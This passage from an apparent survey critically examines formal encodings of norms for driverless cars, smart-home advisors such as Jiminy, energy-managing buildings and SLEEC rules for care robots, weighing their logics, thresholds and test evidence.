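The condition for "the vehicle is on the centre of the road" has a similar fault. If the road has *N* lanes and the vehicle is in lane *n*, the atom is true when *n* ≥ ⌊*N*/*n*⌋ and *n* < *N*, where ⌊ ⌋ means "round down". On a three-lane road, only lane 2 qualifies, which is correct. On a two-lane road, lane 1 fails the first part and lane 2 fails the second, so the atom is never true. Rule 143 restricts passing a vehicle that is making a U-turn from the centre of the road and displays a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign, but the system would never recognise such a vehicle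 on a two-lane road. Turnip cannot detect this kind of mistake because it receives only the atoms evaluated as true.

### "Safe" as a number

For vague atoms such as "the driver can safely overtake", the queries use formulas from traffic research to calculate a safe distance or a safe lane change. If the formula gives 10 metres, a gap of 11 metres makes the atom true and the exception to Rule 140 can apply, but a gap of 9 metres makes it false and overtaking is forbidden. An engineer who raised the threshold to 12 metres would change the law the car follows without changing an encoded rule. Bhuiyan and colleagues acknowledge that the queries supply the extra interpretation the rules need. A lawyer who reviewed only the encoded rules would therefore miss much of the legal judgement in the system.

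The researchers tested the system on eight overtaking scenarios with five manoeuvres each. In each scenario, one was clearly legal, one was clearly illegal, and three were borderline, with values close to the system's thresholds. Thirty-two licensed drivers, including eight driving instructors who took part as experts, watched videos of manoeuvres and judged whether they were legal, giving a reason when they thought one was not. Ten people judged each manoeuvre.

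| What the drivers judged | Judgements | Disagreements with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Legality, clear manoeuvres | 160 | 27 (17%) |
| Legality, borderline manoeuvres | 240 | 95 (40%) |
| Reason for illegality, clear manoeuvres | 67 | 10 (15%) |
| Reason for illegality, borderline manoeuvres | 89 | 35 (39%) |

Bhuiyan and colleagues count both halves of this result as a success, because they expected people to agree with the system about clear cases and to split about evenly on borderline ones. By that standard, the borderline cases could hardly have counted against the system. High agreement would have suggested that its thresholds match human judgement, and low agreement shows that the cases were borderline. The 40% figure does show that the system draws a sharp line where drivers watching a video don't see one.

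The clear cases are a better test, and in those the drivers disagreed with the system about one time in six. Bhuiyan and colleagues mostly blame the drivers. Some of them, including instructors, called a manoeuvre illegal because the car overtook on the left, which Queensland allows in some circumstances. That explanation is fair, but if the drivers didn't know the rules, their agreement with the system is weak evidence too. Both papers also pool the instructors' answers with everyone else's, so they don't show whether instructors agreed with the system more often than other drivers did. Traffic lawyers or police officers would have been better judges.

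The system does not run in real time, and the researchers did not consider its computing performance. To work as a governor, it would need more than speed. If it detects 5.9 seconds into an overtaking manoeuvre that the car must not overtake, the car is already in the other lane and needs an instruction for what to do next.

### Monitors built on temporal logic

Most researchers who formalise traffic rules for monitoring use temporal logic, which has operators for time but none for obligation. In linear temporal logic, □*p* means that *p* is true now and at every later moment, and ◇*p* means that *p* is true now or at some later moment. The formula ○*p* means that *p* is true at the next moment, and *p* U *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* is true. A monitor tests such formulas against a trace, a sequence of situations.

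Albert Rizaldi and colleagues wrote German traffic rules in this logic and built a verified checker for them in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant behind most LogiKEy work. They tested it on recorded traffic, where it checked overtaking and safe distances. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, point out that Rizaldi's formulas treat "overtaking" as an atom, so something outside the logic has to decide when a car is overtaking. The verification does not cover that decision, just as Turnip's reasoning does not cover the Queensland queries.

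Esterle and colleagues instead build overtaking out of simpler atoms. They divide the free space around every other road user into four regions: in front, behind, left and right. A manoeuvre is then a sequence of regions. To overtake a van on the left, for example, a car moves from behind it to its left and then to its front. With *b*, *r* and *f* for "behind the van", "to its right" and "in front of it", a ban on overtaking on the right could be written as:

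□¬(*b* ∧ ○(*r* ∧ (*r* U *f*)))

This means that the car is never behind the van at one moment and then to its right until it is in front.

This method checks manoeuvres before the car drives them, unlike the Queensland system. The planner predicts how the other vehicles will move, lists the possible sequences of regions, and passes each sequence to a standard model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a formula. The planner then calculates an exact path only within a sequence that obeys the rules.

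However, a plan covers only a few seconds, while the logic is defined over infinite traces. Esterle and colleagues therefore repeat the plan's last situation forever, and they warn that this may cause inaccuracies. If a rule required a car to return to its lane eventually, a plan that ended halfway through overtaking would fail, because the repeated situation would keep the car in the wrong lane.

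Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, built a monitor for Chinese law. They found 25 articles that govern how people drive motor vehicles and divided them into more than 90 clauses. Their formulas use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. The monitor is meant to run inside the car and read the planner's decisions, so that it can warn of a violation before the car commits one. Four of the articles on expressway driving show how the law becomes a set of measurements:

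| Article | What the law requires | What the monitor tests |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | A car changing lanes must not affect vehicles driving normally in the other lane | Distance and time to collision stay above chosen minimums |
| 78 | Speed stays between 60 and 120 km/h, with higher minimums in some lanes, unless signs differ | The same numbers |
| 80 | The gap is at least 100 metres above 100 km/h; at lower speeds it may shrink "appropriately", but not below 50 metres | The gap is over 100 metres above 100 km/h, and over 50 metres otherwise |
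| 82 | Cars do not drive on the lines between lanes | The car does not stay on a line longer than a chosen time |

Article 78 contains numbers, and the encoding of Article 80 drops only the word "appropriately". Article 44 gives no number, so the researchers had to choose thresholds, which they propose to do by analysing how people drive. This method is practical, but it makes common practice the legal standard. If most drivers cut in too closely, the monitor will accept that behaviour.

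The researchers tested the monitor on recorded trips on Chinese highways and at an intersection with traffic lights. The monitor found high rates of speed and distance violations in congested sections of the highways. This is expected, because nobody in a traffic jam drives at 60 km/h or keeps 50 metres from the car in front. Few police officers would fine all these drivers, so a literal encoding can misstate how the law works in practice, as with the German rule on solid lines. The recordings also did not include the drivers' decisions, so the researchers inferred them from the vehicles' movements. The test therefore could not show how well the monitor would work with a real planner's decisions.

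### Violations and permissions in temporal logic

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, argue that temporal logic is the wrong tool for reasoning about duties, for the same reason that a logic of necessity is. If "the car ought to stay in its lane" becomes □*lane*, a car that leaves its lane contradicts the rule instead of violating it, and engineers cannot use the logic to derive what the car should do next. They also distinguish four statements that engineers can easily confuse: the car *will* change lanes, it *can* change lanes, it *sees to it* that it changes lanes, and it *ought* to change lanes. A car that slides into the next lane on a slippery patch has changed lanes without seeing to it that it did.

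The first part of this argument is not a problem for detecting violations with a monitor, which tests whether a trace satisfies □*lane* without assuming that □*lane* is true. If the trace fails, the monitor reports a violation and derives nothing else.

Duties that arise from a violation are harder to handle. Suppose a driver who gets too close to the car ahead must restore the gap within five seconds. An engineer could write a single formula requiring that the gap always be either adequate or restored in time. But a car that got too close every minute and dropped back in time would satisfy this formula just as well as a car that always kept its distance. The engineer could instead use two formulas and record which one fails, but then the surrounding program, not the logic, would capture the fact that one duty exists because the car violated the other.

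Permissions cause a similar difficulty. Under Chinese law, a driver at a red light may turn right if this does not interfere with others. A temporal formula can exclude right turns from the ban on passing a red light, but it cannot state that they are permitted. If another rule forbids the turn, there is no permission for that rule to conflict with. Defeasible deontic logic represents the permission as a separate rule, which an encoder can rank above or below the prohibition. A governor that has to explain why a turn is lawful needs this explicit permission, unlike a monitor that only flags violations.

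### Duties derived from the value of choices

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic by the philosopher John Horty called dominance act utilitarianism. The Queensland system starts from written rules, whereas this logic derives duties from how good the possible futures are:

1. The possible futures form a branching tree. Each complete branch is a history, and each history has a number for its value.
2. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the car has taken it.
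3. One action dominates another if it leads to better histories whatever the other road users do.
4. An action is optimal if no other available action dominates it.
5. The car ought to see to it that *A* if and only if every optimal action guarantees *A*.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, apply this to a car behind a slower one. The car can stay in its lane or pass in the oncoming lane. Every history in which it stays has a higher value, because staying avoids the risk of a head-on collision, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those in which it gets back quickly, so it ought to return to its lane within two time steps. This contrary-to-duty obligation comes from the same values as the original one, so nobody has to write a separate rule for it. The Queensland car needed this kind of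 obligation once it was in the other lane.

The method can also produce duties nobody intended, because anything that all the optimal actions guarantee becomes obligatory. If those actions all happen to keep the motor's energy use below some level, the car has a duty to do that too. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this because staying below that level is a necessary condition for the best outcome. This approach makes sense for an engineer who wants to know what a controller is committed to, but it is a strange account of law.

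They used the logic to analyse Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules proposed by Intel's Mobileye division. The proposal aims for zero accidents if every car follows the rules. In short, they are:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.
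- To change lanes, you do not have to wait forever for a perfect gap.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents because they found them too vague to formalise. The other rules were less clear than they look. "Do not hit someone from behind" could mean that the car must guarantee it never does so. But with other drivers around, hardly any single action can guarantee that for long, so the car would constantly violate the rule. The rule could also mean that the car must not deliberately cause a collision, which is easier to obey but demands much less.

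More strangely, the rule on right of way can oblige a car to make others yield. Suppose the rule requires that either the car does not proceed or everyone else yields. If the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, the rule can be satisfied only if the others yield, so the car acquires a duty to make them do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable and propose a more passive wording, "if the car has not received the right of way, it does not proceed". This does not seem to fix the problem, because the new wording is equivalent to "either the car does not proceed or it has received the right of way". By the same reasoning, the sliding car would have a duty to ensure that it receives the right of way.

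The same two researchers encoded the rule on lane changes in two different ways. In 2020 they paraphrased it as "you should not wait forever" and encoded it as an obligation to refrain from waiting for the perfect gap. In 2021 they paraphrased it as "you do not have to wait" and encoded it as a permission. A car with the permission can still drive cautiously, while one with the obligation sometimes has to push into an imperfect gap.

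Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism of RSS concerns accidents between other vehicles. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding collisions it is involved in. But a car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind brake too, causing a crash further back. They interpret RSS as allowing a car not to refrain from facilitating such an accident. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so they conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

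The conclusion is plausible, but the proof covers less than the example suggests. In this logic, a car brings about an accident only if its action guarantees the accident whatever everyone else does. Repeated braking only makes an accident more likely. The analysis also omits the rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. As worded, that rule is not limited to the car's own accidents. A revised RSS would have to specify how much risk a car may create for others, which this logic does not measure.

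Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that tests whether a controller has a given duty. For each available action, it calculates the best and worst possible values. It discards any action whose best value is below another action's worst, then checks whether all the remaining actions guarantee the required result. The researchers applied the program to a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. The controller had no duty to avoid all collisions, because another car can always hit it, and in this logic avoiding collisions is a duty for the drivers as a group.

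In a modified version, the car can choose whether to yield. When yielding had a high enough value, the car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. When the researchers changed the numbers so that not yielding was also optimal, the car lost that duty and gained permission to drive aggressively. They also considered an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. The original model permitted this, but making courteous cruising the optimal choice removed the permission. Here too, much of the normative judgement is made in choosing the numbers, and the formulas show which duties and permissions follow.

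### An adviser on the Highway Code

A car can also consult the rules while it drives. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code, left out those that do not apply to autonomous cars, and wrote 313 rules in Prolog. The car sends the adviser its beliefs about the situation, its intentions, and whether this is an emergency. The adviser returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should", following the code's own distinction. For example, if the car's fog lights are on in clear weather, the list includes turning them off, labelled "must". The car's own software makes the final decision, so the adviser, unlike a governor, cannot block an action.

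Collenette and colleagues tested two simulated drivers at a traffic light, while overtaking and while turning right across traffic. One followed all the advice and drove well. The other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "musts". It stopped at red lights, but stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. They would have failed it on a driving test. This is good evidence against discarding every "should" when encoding the rules.

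The adviser always told the car that it must show consideration for others and must not drive dangerously, but both rules are vague. The morally bankrupt driver was supposed to obey every "must", but it couldn't tell what these two required because the detail was in the more specific recommendations.

The labels cannot express permissions. Under Rule 226, drivers *may* use fog lights when visibility is seriously reduced, but in the encoded version they *should*, so a car that follows all the advice would turn them on every time. The adviser also does not check its recommendations for conflicts, and it does not rank the sources of rules, such as police instructions and road signs.

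It is fast, however. A query about a red light, with 15 beliefs and one intention, took about a millisecond on a desktop computer, not counting the time needed to form the beliefs. One of those beliefs is "the road ahead is clear", the kind of atom that the Queensland researchers needed queries and thresholds to decide. Collenette and colleagues also assume that the car reports its beliefs honestly. They note that a regulator could not always assume this, citing Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road.

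### Separating violations from excuses

The Queensland system gives a single verdict on each manoeuvre, whereas *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) divides the work between two components, much as a traffic camera records an offence and an official later decides whether to issue a fine. The paper encodes Highway Code rules on junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog. Its simulation has three roads and two junctions, with human drivers, autonomous cars, ambulances and pedestrians.

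Monitoring agents watch parts of the road and detect only what a camera could, such as a vehicle's speed and position and the colour of the light. If a vehicle faces a red light and has not stopped, the monitor records a potential violation. A second component, the validator, has more information about the vehicle and checks whether the rules allowed it to enter the junction. If they did, the violation is "mitigated" and there is no penalty. Otherwise it is punishable. For example, entering on red is punishable for an ordinary car, but an ambulance is excused unless it had to give way to another vehicle.

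This division is sensible because the monitor needs only a few atoms that sensors can measure, and someone can consider the harder questions later. But the validator's result would come too late for a car that is still driving. The simulation also treats all sensor readings as correct.

The term "mitigated violation" covers both lawful exceptions and violations that may go unpunished. An ambulance that may lawfully pass a red light has not violated anything, because the exception removes the duty to stop. A driver who speeds to deal with a medical emergency may have broken the law and still escape a penalty. Sartor and colleagues mention such a driver, but their validator tests only whether the rules permitted the action. The published ambulance rule also checks only that the vehicle is an ambulance, not that it is on an emergency call.

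The validator treats an action as punishable whenever it cannot derive a permission, so an excuse missing from the encoded rules cannot clear the driver. If a police officer waved a car through a red light and the rules did not mention police officers, the validator would find the violation punishable.

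## Settling conflicts between residents, manufacturers and the law in a smart home

In a smart home, norms come from residents, manufacturers and lawmakers who have never agreed on how to rank them, whereas a driverless car mostly follows the law of one country, which ranks many of its own rules. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) gives the standard example. A smart home with indoor cameras and air sensors detects marijuana in a teenager's room, where possession is illegal under local law. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

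### Arguments for and against calling the police

Each party in the example has a few norms:

- The parents regard smoking marijuana as bad behaviour. If their child behaves badly, the house should tell them, and once they know, it should not tell the police.
- The teenager, who counts as part of the family, adds that nobody should infer illegality from smoking for a medical purpose.
- The manufacturer wants to obey the law and do good to its customers, which means not reporting them to the police unless the law requires it.
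- Under the law, a minor who smokes marijuana behaves illegally, and the house should tell the police about illegal behaviour.

Formal argumentation, a theory of reasoning with conflicting claims, links facts and norms into arguments and records which arguments attack which. Here there are five:

| Argument | Source | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Do not tell the police, because the parents will know and can deal with it | B |
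| B | Law | Tell the police, because the smoking is illegal | A, C |
| C | Manufacturer | Do not tell the police, because the house should protect its customers' privacy | B |
| D | Teenager | If the smoking is medical, it does not follow that it is illegal | B |
| E | Sensors | The smoking is recreational | D |

In a diagram of the attacks, two-way arrows join B to A and C because B's conclusion is the opposite of theirs. A one-way arrow runs from D to B because D blocks the inference from smoking to illegality without supporting a different action. Another runs from E to D because E contradicts D's assumption.

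The next task is to find sets of arguments that can stand together. No member of such a set may attack another, and if an outside argument attacks a member, some member must attack it back. A set that cannot be enlarged without breaking these rules is a preferred extension. Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every preferred extension and D belongs to none. B attacks A and C in return, and E protects B from D, so {B, E} is one preferred extension. A and C also attack B in return, so {A, C, E} is the other. The first supports calling the police and the second opposes it. A more cautious method, the grounded extension, accepts only E and the arguments that E defends. E cannot fully defend any other argument, so the house would get no advice.

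The case for calling the police depends heavily on E. If the house cannot determine whether the smoking is medical, nothing counters D, and D defeats B. The only preferred extension is then {A, C, D}, so the house does not call the police. Cameras and air sensors are poorly suited to determining whether somebody has a prescription.

To break the tie, Liao and colleagues assign values to the norms and rank them: legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. They offer two ways to compare sets of values. Under the "democratic" one, a set is at least as good as a rival if, for each of the rival's values, it has one ranked at least as high. The arguments for calling the police promote legality, which outranks every value on the other side, so the house calls them. Under the "elitist" one, a set is at least as good if none of its values ranks below the rival's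 lowest. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so they tie. The same norms and ranking can therefore lead the house to call the police or leave the conflict unresolved, depending on a technical choice that few residents would know about.

### How the Jiminy advisor represents norms

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, replaced the ranking of values with a procedure that ranks stakeholders only as a last resort. They named the advisor after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. It can serve as a governor that restricts what a device may do. Since a house cannot consult a legislator every time it smells smoke, software "avatars" inside the device represent the stakeholders. Each avatar holds norms of up to three kinds:

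- A constitutive norm classifies something, for example "a minor's smoking marijuana counts as illegal behaviour".
- A regulative norm creates an obligation, for example "if there is illegal behaviour, tell the police".
- A permissive norm creates an exception, for example "if the smoker has a prescription, the house may keep quiet".

An argument starts from observed facts, passes through any number of constitutive norms and may end with one regulative or permissive norm. One obligation therefore cannot trigger another, which rules out the deontic detachment that helped cause the data-protection contradiction. It also rules out argument A as drafted in the 2019 paper, which moves from "the house should tell the parents" to a norm that applies once they know. Under the restriction, the parents' objection would not exist until the house had actually told them. To run the example on the 2023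 advisor, whoever encodes the norms would have to simplify the parents' norm to "if our child behaves badly, do not tell the police" and the manufacturer's to "do not report what customers do at home".

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the kinds of argument involved. Observed facts outrank classifications, and both outrank obligations. Permissions also outrank obligations, because they encode exceptions. Two conflicting obligations defeat each other and produce two extensions, so a dilemma does not make every action obligatory, as it would in standard deontic logic.

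The advisor first checks whether the situation meets the conditions of at least one regulative or constitutive norm. If it doesn't, the device follows its ordinary program. For example, if a house's stakeholders wrote nothing about vaping, the advisor would give no advice about it.

### Three ways to resolve a dilemma

The advisor first looks at each stakeholder separately. In the simplified marijuana example, the parents' norms require the house to tell them and not the police. The manufacturer's norm also forbids telling the police, while the law's norms require it. Nobody objects to telling the parents, so the dilemma concerns only the police. Liao and colleagues demonstrate their three methods on a different case, but applied to this one they work as follows:

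1. **Combine the arguments.** Each argument still uses one stakeholder's norms, but it can now defeat the others' arguments. Here the law's argument ties with both objections, so the dilemma remains. If the teenager had a prescription and the parents' norms included the exception for prescriptions, this permission would defeat the duty to tell the police. The advisor would return "tell the parents" and "do not tell the police".
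2. **Combine the norms.** An argument can now use norms from several stakeholders. In the basic example this produces nothing new. But suppose the law allowed a house to keep quiet about "disciplinary matters" without defining them, and the parents' norms classified marijuana as one. Neither side could build the argument alone. Together, their norms yield a permission that defeats the duty to tell the police, and the advice is the same as before.
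3. **Rank the stakeholders.** The advisor has norms of its own about who takes priority in which circumstances. If one of them ranks the law above the parents and the manufacturer whenever behaviour is illegal, the house tells both the parents and the police. Ranking the law above the parents alone would not be enough, because the manufacturer's objection would still tie with it. If a norm instead ranks the parents above the law when nobody is in danger, the house tells only the parents.

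In the published demonstration, a smart speaker in Norway picks up signs of a serious threat to society. The user's norms are to protect privacy and to report such threats. The manufacturer's norm is to collect data without explicit permission when there is a threat. The law's norms are to comply with the law and, for companies doing business legally in Norway, with the GDPR. Comparing the stakeholders' positions separately gives three pairs of conflicting obligations. Combining the arguments reduces the number to two, but combining the norms raises it to five. One reason is that the manufacturer's norms classify it as doing business legally in Norway, which triggers the law's GDPR norm and creates a new obligation. Ranking the law first removes all the conflicts. The speaker then complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat, but does not protect the user's privacy.

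It is strange for a device to follow a data protection law and decline to protect privacy. This happens because the list of incompatible statements shared by all the stakeholders includes "comply with the law" and "protect the privacy of users" as opposites. Whoever writes that list can create or remove a dilemma without changing anyone's norms.

The rise from two conflicts to five also matters for devices that must decide quickly. Liao and colleagues suggest that such devices work through the methods until a deadline, and they expect later stages to give better advice in general. However, a speaker that ran out of time after the second method would have more conflicts than one that stopped after the first.

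### When a permission defeats a duty

Awkwardly, the fixed order among kinds of norm gives a milder instruction from the parents a stronger effect. "Do not tell the police" is an obligation, so it only ties with the law's obligation, whereas "the house may leave the police out of it" is a permission, so it defeats the law's obligation.

Ranking the law first does not correct this, because the ranking only reorders arguments of the same kind. A permission from the parents still defeats an obligation from the law. Liao and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin for the principle that when a higher authority permits something, a lower one can no longer prohibit it. But their definitions let a permission defeat an obligation regardless of who granted the permission. One fix is to let a permission defeat only obligations set by stakeholders who rank no higher than the one who granted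 it. The advisor would then need a ranking from the start, which the procedure is designed to avoid.

### Who counts, and who ranks them

Liao and colleagues think that everyone affected by a device's moral behaviour should have a say, but they don't provide a procedure for choosing whom to include, and that choice can change the result. In the marijuana example, the teenager has no avatar of his own. If he had one with the norm "do not tell my parents", even the undisputed part of the advice would become a dilemma. A visiting friend who was smoking with him would have no say.

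Someone also has to decide what each avatar contains. The example assumes a legal duty to report illegal behaviour, but many legal systems impose no general duty on private people to report crimes. Without that norm, nothing in the example favours calling the police. The manufacturer's original norm is also disputable, because it made an exception for reports that the law requires. If the law requires this report, argument C should fail rather than tie with B.

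Liao and colleagues expected in 2019 that certification authorities would supply the ranking of values when they approved a device, and that users might set it themselves if the device was not critical. A family that moved privacy to the top would reverse the verdict under the democratic comparison. The 2023 version takes the advisor's ranking norms as given. Its one safeguard prevents a stakeholder from using its own defeated description of the situation to trigger a norm that ranks that stakeholder first. Liao and colleagues also noted in 2019 that a party may have an unfair advantage if it writes its norms after seeing everyone else's.

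When the ranking still leaves a dilemma, Liao and colleagues suggest either letting the device choose freely or giving it the obligations from a largest group of extensions that contains no dilemma. They leave both options open because they think the right one depends on the device and the situation. With a free choice, the house could still call the police, so the governor would impose no limits when the stakeholders disagreed most.

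Afterwards, a resident can ask the house for an explanation. In the 2019 version, the house would tell the teenager that it called the police because it is illegal for a minor to smoke marijuana and it should report illegal behaviour. It would add that it rejected his parents' objection because it accepted the law's argument. This reason is circular, since the house accepted the law's argument partly because it had rejected the objection. The ranking of values breaks the circle, so a useful explanation has to include it. The 2023 version gives better explanations because it can identify the ranking norm that removed an objection.

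Liao and colleagues also consider an "off" switch that would let users stop the advisor from restricting the device. The switch would protect residents from a bad ranking, but it would also let them remove the law's influence whenever they liked.

### Evidence and later work on Jiminy

The evidence for the advisor consists of mathematical proofs and worked examples. One theorem shows that the facts, classifications and obligations within an extension never contradict one another. No theorem guarantees that a given method will resolve a dilemma, and Liao and colleagues leave the question of when it will to future work. The formal examples also don't test the advisor in a household. A trial would be needed to find out whether the sensors recognise marijuana, whether families can write norms that match what they want, and whether they still accept those norms after the house has acted on them.

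*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis, builds on Jiminy and criticises it. Because the avatars' norms are open to all, a manufacturer might have to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies. Opponents can also use a stakeholder's own information against it, which gives everyone a reason to disclose as little as possible. The advisor needs a lot of hand-written knowledge, and it must judge actions before anyone knows their consequences. Alcaraz instead uses avatars to judge a learning agent's actions after the fact. Alcaraz tested this approach on a simulated taxi, so the results provide no evidence about homes.

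A project running from 2025 to 2028 addresses the complaint about openness. According to the University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, the avatars in the project's "Dialogue Jiminy" will try to persuade each other, and each will control which norms it puts forward. This would let a manufacturer keep its secrets, but it might also favour the party with the best-designed avatar, which is unlikely to be the family. In April 2026 the university's *Publications* page for the project listed only the 2023 paper.

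The project also plans to use language models to turn stakeholders' informal norms into formal rules and to explain decisions in plain English. The University of Luxembourg's *Organization* page lists autonomous cars and food recommendation as the case studies. Translating norms for a home assistant would need great care. A parent who says "you needn't call the police" may mean the same as one who says "don't call the police", but under the 2023 definitions the first sentence overrides the law and the second only ties with it.

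### Buildings run by defeasible rules

Work on defeasible rules for appliances deals with more ordinary conflicts, mostly about energy. *Non-monotonic reasoning rules for energy efficiency* (Tomazzoli, Cristani and colleagues, 2017) starts from rules close to everyday language, including limits on time and power, and derives which devices should be on or off. *Applications of Linear Defeasible Logic* (Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues, 2019) adds resources that a rule uses up. Suppose a house has three kilowatts to spare, and one resident's rule would use them for the oven while another's would use them to charge the car. In ordinary defeasible logic, both rules could rely on the same three kilowatts, but in the extended logic, whichever rule applies first uses them up. This represents the scarcity correctly, but the result can depend on the order in which the rules apply, so someone still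 has to decide that order.

*Rule-based Approaches for Energy Savings in an Ambient Intelligence Environment* (Stavropoulos, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ran in a building at a Greek university. Its emergency rules override the administrator's rules, which override the occupants' preferences. Suppose it is 11 p.m., somebody is in the room, and the temperature is 30°C. The occupant's rule turns the cooler on above 28°C. One of the administrator's rules forbids switching it off while someone is there, but another, which takes priority, requires switching it off after 10 p.m., so the cooler goes off. If carbon dioxide then rises too high, the emergency rules sound an alarm and also require the cooler to be off.

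This amounts to using Jiminy's last method first, with a fixed ranking. Occupants can write simple rules without seeing anyone else's, whereas in an ordinary rule system they would have to list every exception, including energy-saving mode and emergencies. But a fixed ranking can also produce bad results. In the sample rules, an occupant can ask for the cooler to go off when the room is not hot. The administrator's rule against switching it off while someone is present outranks this request, so outside energy-saving mode the cooler keeps running, which wastes energy and annoys the occupant.

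The sample rules also contain no obligations or permissions. They conclude "switch the cooler off" rather than "the house ought to switch the cooler off", so the system cannot represent a violated norm.

The experiment ran from 15 to 26 June 2013, with the previous ten days as a baseline. Stavropoulos and colleagues used two programs at different times of day. From 6 to 8 a.m., a simple program without defeasible logic kept lights off in rooms where it detected no movement, because cleaners had been leaving them on. It cut consumption in those two hours by 41%, or about 4% of the building's daily use, excluding its data centre. The program with defeasible rules ran for the rest of the day and produced no apparent savings. The researchers think this was because staff were at their desks using the equipment, so there was little waste to prevent. Because the two programs had different tasks,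 the result does not show that defeasible rules are worse at saving energy. The experiment also provides little evidence of whether they settle conflicts well, since it measured electricity use and not whether occupants accepted the decisions.

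## Writing and checking social rules for robots

A robot that helps people dress, eat and exercise needs norms that aren't in any statute. These norms must cover when it may interrupt someone, whether it should open the curtains for a patient who is half dressed, and whether it should phone a man's daughter when he has fallen and asked the robot not to worry her. British care regulations require providers to protect people's privacy and independence, but they don't specify what a robot should do in these cases.

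Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed a way to write such norms down as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Dignity, one of their examples, is too abstract for a robot to follow, but for a care robot it might mean calling a user "Professor" or "Rabbi", letting her make her own tea if she prefers to, or helping her put on religious clothing. They want the people who design robots to have empathy, since they don't expect to build it into the robots themselves.

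### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues derive rules in five stages:

1. Identify the principles that bear on the robot's work, such as privacy, autonomy and the prevention of harm.
2. Match each principle to things the robot can sense or do, and write preliminary rules.
3. Look for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that the rules raise.
4. Find conflicts and resolve as many as possible.
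5. Label the rules, assess their impact, and refine them with exceptions.

The second stage often needs a measurable proxy, because no sensor can measure a principle such as autonomy. For a home-care robot, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's spoken assent. This is practical, but it replaces the principle with a single true-or-false proposition, which causes one of the defects described below.

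The finished rules are in a small formal language that stays close to English. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give this rule for a robot that helps people dress, here with its variable names spelled out:

- **when** the user asks for the curtains to be opened
- **then** open them within 60 seconds
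- **unless** the user is underdressed, **then** refuse within 30 seconds
- **unless** the user's distress is above medium, **then** open them within 60 seconds

The first line is the trigger, and the second is the response with its time limit. Each "unless" clause overrides what comes before it, so the order of the clauses determines which value prevails. Here privacy outweighs the request, and severe distress outweighs privacy. The robot may have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice, so much of the judgement depends on how the boundary of "medium" is set, just as it depended on the distance thresholds in the Queensland overtaking system.

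The language has no separate operators for obligation and permission. A response works as a duty, and an "unless" clause without a response cancels the duty. Every ban must end at some point, because a permanent ban would disable one of the robot's abilities. The experts who tried the language called this its main constraint. In the case of the man on the floor, a rule can forbid the robot to call his daughter for a set number of minutes, but not permanently.

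A rule can also include a fallback for a missed deadline, introduced by "otherwise". For example, if the user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to agree on another attempt, and otherwise it calls for support. This resembles a contrary-to-duty obligation, but *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the semantics so that a robot that misses the first deadline and then carries out the fallback has fulfilled the rule. The single temporal formula for restoring a car's following distance has the same weakness.

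### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues work through three rules for their home-care robot, a prototype that helps a user with mild impairments cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency:

- **R1:** at mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- **R2:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
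- **R3:** when the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each rule looks sensible alone, but R2 and R3 can conflict. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. R2 requires a call by minute 3, while R3 forbids any call until minute 4, so the robot has to break one of them. The same conflict occurs whenever the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the refusal. If it sounds later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time.

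Calinescu and colleagues report that a toolkit called SLEEC-TK detects this conflict. It translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for systems that react to events, in which a special event marks each unit of time. A model checker then compares the rules two at a time. The tool built by Feng and colleagues, LEGOS-SLEEC, considers the whole set at once. Its search for this kind of conflict goes roughly as follows:

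1. Translate the rules into first-order logic, with a time for each event.
2. Look for a history in which the robot has not yet broken any rule and a further rule has just begun to apply.
3. Check whether bans already in force cover the entire period in which the robot would have to respond.
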